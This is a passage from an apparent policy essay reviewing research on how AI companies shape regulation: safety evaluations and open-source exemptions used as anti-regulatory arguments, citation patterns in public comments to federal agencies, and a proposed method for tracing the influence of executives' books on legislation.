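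All 11 types are arguments for fewer, later or voluntary rules. None is the warning of danger that Ng attributes to large companies. This is evidence that his account does not describe the industry's usual message between late 2023 and early 2025. The evidence is weaker than it seems, because the coders were searching for ways of justifying capture and might not have counted a warning of danger among them.

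Companies can also use safety as an argument against regulation. In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) start from the legal scholar Tim Wu's distinction between avoiding a law and changing it. As an example of avoidance, they describe a 2018 agreement in which Google and Mastercard used encryption to match online advertisements with purchases in shops. Google said neither company could see the other's personally identifiable information, a claim that helps support an argument that privacy law does not apply.

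Their main example for changing the law is evaluations, the tests developers use to find out what a model can do. Companies present these tests as rigorous enough to support voluntary promises, such as adding safeguards once a model passes a certain level of ability, but describe the science as too young for binding law. OpenAI called it "nascent" in 2023. In a 2024 letter on SB 1047, Amodei wrote that this was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Companies then help fund more research on evaluations, which makes the voluntary system look more credible and gives governments another reason to wait.

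Yew and Judge also show large companies using open source's good reputation to escape regulation, sometimes for models whose openness is in dispute, such as Meta's Llama. In 2021 Google asked the EU to leave open-source software out of the AI Act, and the final law contains an exemption. The AI Alliance, whose members include Meta and IBM, sought exceptions for open models in SB 1047. Ng, by contrast, thinks that large companies use talk of safety to suppress open source.

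The essay does not claim that the techniques fail to protect people, only that they can also serve a second purpose. It analyses selected examples, so it cannot show how common the practice is. It also does not show that the practice led a legislature to choose voluntary standards. Amodei's later conduct is some evidence that he was sincere, because by June 2026 he was asking for compulsory testing. Someone who had mentioned the immaturity of the science only to delay regulation would have had little reason to stop delaying it.

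### The evidence companies give regulators

American agencies usually have to invite public comments before they issue a rule. Some scholars fear that companies use this procedure for "information capture", overwhelming officials with technical material that only the industry can produce. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tested part of this idea by counting the sources that commenters cited.

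The researchers collected 13,698 comments on 40 proposed AI rules and requests for information from 10 federal agencies. Removing short comments, duplicates and mass campaigns left 2,664. They used a language model to extract the citations, and it found between 81 and 90 percent of those that people had marked by hand in a sample. They then compared six kinds of commenter, adjusting for comment length.

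Businesses cited sources less than every other kind of organisation. The researchers estimated that a business comment of typical length had about 4 citations, compared with nearly 7 for a trade association and more than 9 for a university or civil society group. Businesses mostly cited websites, while universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate businesses did.

Tran and colleagues found no reliable difference in how much businesses and other organisations cited their own work. They had also expected businesses to do so more, as food companies had done in public health consultations. Of all self-citation, 55 percent came from 38 organisations, including 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses and 9 universities. However, 64 percent of businesses' self-citations were to preprints, papers that had not yet gone through peer review, compared with 38.5 percent for universities.

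The researchers found little support for the idea that comments alone are a means of information capture. That seems right about volume. But "business" covers much more than AI developers, so the average may be a poor guide to OpenAI or Google. Companies can also leave sourced arguments to their trade associations, which cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses.

Tran and colleagues go further, calling civil society groups "honest brokers" who widen a regulator's options and businesses "issue advocates" who narrow them. Citation counts cannot show this, since a group can cite 20 sources that all favour the same remedy. The researchers did not record which policies the comments supported, so the study cannot show whether companies wanted barriers to entry or fewer rules. They also could not test the comments' influence, because many of the proposals have not led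 to a regulation.

### Executives' books as agenda-setting

None of these studies examines executives' books, though the books would seem to be a form of agenda-setting, the channel of influence that Wei's interviewees named most often. Their examples of agenda-setting were mostly conversations with officials, workshops, presentations and companies' published safety policies. One expert worried that a company that announces a policy for itself "essentially" sets the agenda for regulation.

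Books could plausibly work in the same way. A European think tank executive told Wei that the most important stage may be before anyone drafts a law, because that stage determines what the draft looks like. A book can describe a problem and propose a remedy then, when opponents have no bill to attack. It may also raise its author's status, and another interviewee thought that politicians adopt executives' views partly because they want to be close to "the cool tech CEO".

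Three of Birhane and colleagues' categories might cover a book. A "public facing campaign" uses the media to attack something or to promote a misleadingly favourable story about a company. "Hyping technologies" means claiming abilities for AI without evidence, and "ethics washing" means claiming to protect safety without acting accordingly. *The Coming Wave* would count as hype if its warnings were baseless, or as ethics washing if Suleyman ignored his own advice. But the scheme has no category for a sincere, well-supported warning that comes with a proposal for a self-serving rule, which is the hardest case in this dispute. The team also excluded opinion pieces from their sample of articles, which would have removed most of what executives write for newspapers.

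Yew and Judge come closest to studying executives' own writing. They treat an essay by Zuckerberg praising open source and Amodei's letter as part of how companies frame regulation. They analyse the companies' arguments but do not trace who read them or what those readers did next.

### What a study of the books would need

Researchers would first need to compare the books with other proposals, such as those of academics who fear the same dangers. If these academics recommend licences as often as executives do, commercial interest explains little of the executives' support for licences. Coders could read each proposal without knowing who wrote it and record how its costs would fall on large firms, small firms and open-weight developers. The researchers should report how often the coders' answers matched before they discussed them, as Birhane and colleagues did.

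The next step would be to look for the books' ideas in what governments produced. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analyses the themes of the Senate's 2023 and 2024 AI oversight hearings, the series in which Altman proposed his licensing agency. *Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026) compares public submissions on the White House's AI Action Plan with the plan itself, using topic modelling, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together. Either method would work on books, and researchers could also search the comments that Tran and colleagues collected for citations of *The Coming Wave* or *Genesis*.

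A match between a book's proposal and a bill would not be enough to show influence. Altman asked the Senate to require licences four months before Suleyman's *The Coming Wave* came out, so a licensing rule in a later bill may not have come from Suleyman. Distinctive proposals, such as his AI Audit Authority, would be easier to trace than common ones. Interviews with congressional staff and records of officials' meetings could then show whether the people who drafted a bill had read the book or met its author.

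An experiment could test whether an executive's name makes a proposal more persuasive. Researchers would give people the same passage in favour of licensing, telling half of them that a chief executive wrote it and the other half that a professor did. If support for licensing was 50 percent in one group and 40 percent in the other, they would need about 780 people, split evenly, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Congress has only 535 members, so the researchers would have to recruit staff or members of the public.

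The study would also have to compare each book with what the author's company said in private. Wei and colleagues report that many companies that favour regulation in public are much less supportive in private, so a book might call for a licence while the company's lobbyists worked against it. Tran and colleagues used a freedom of information request to obtain comments that agencies had not published, and similar requests could produce some correspondence between companies and agencies. But the federal freedom of information law does not apply to Congress, where lobbyists would try to change the wording of a licensing bill.
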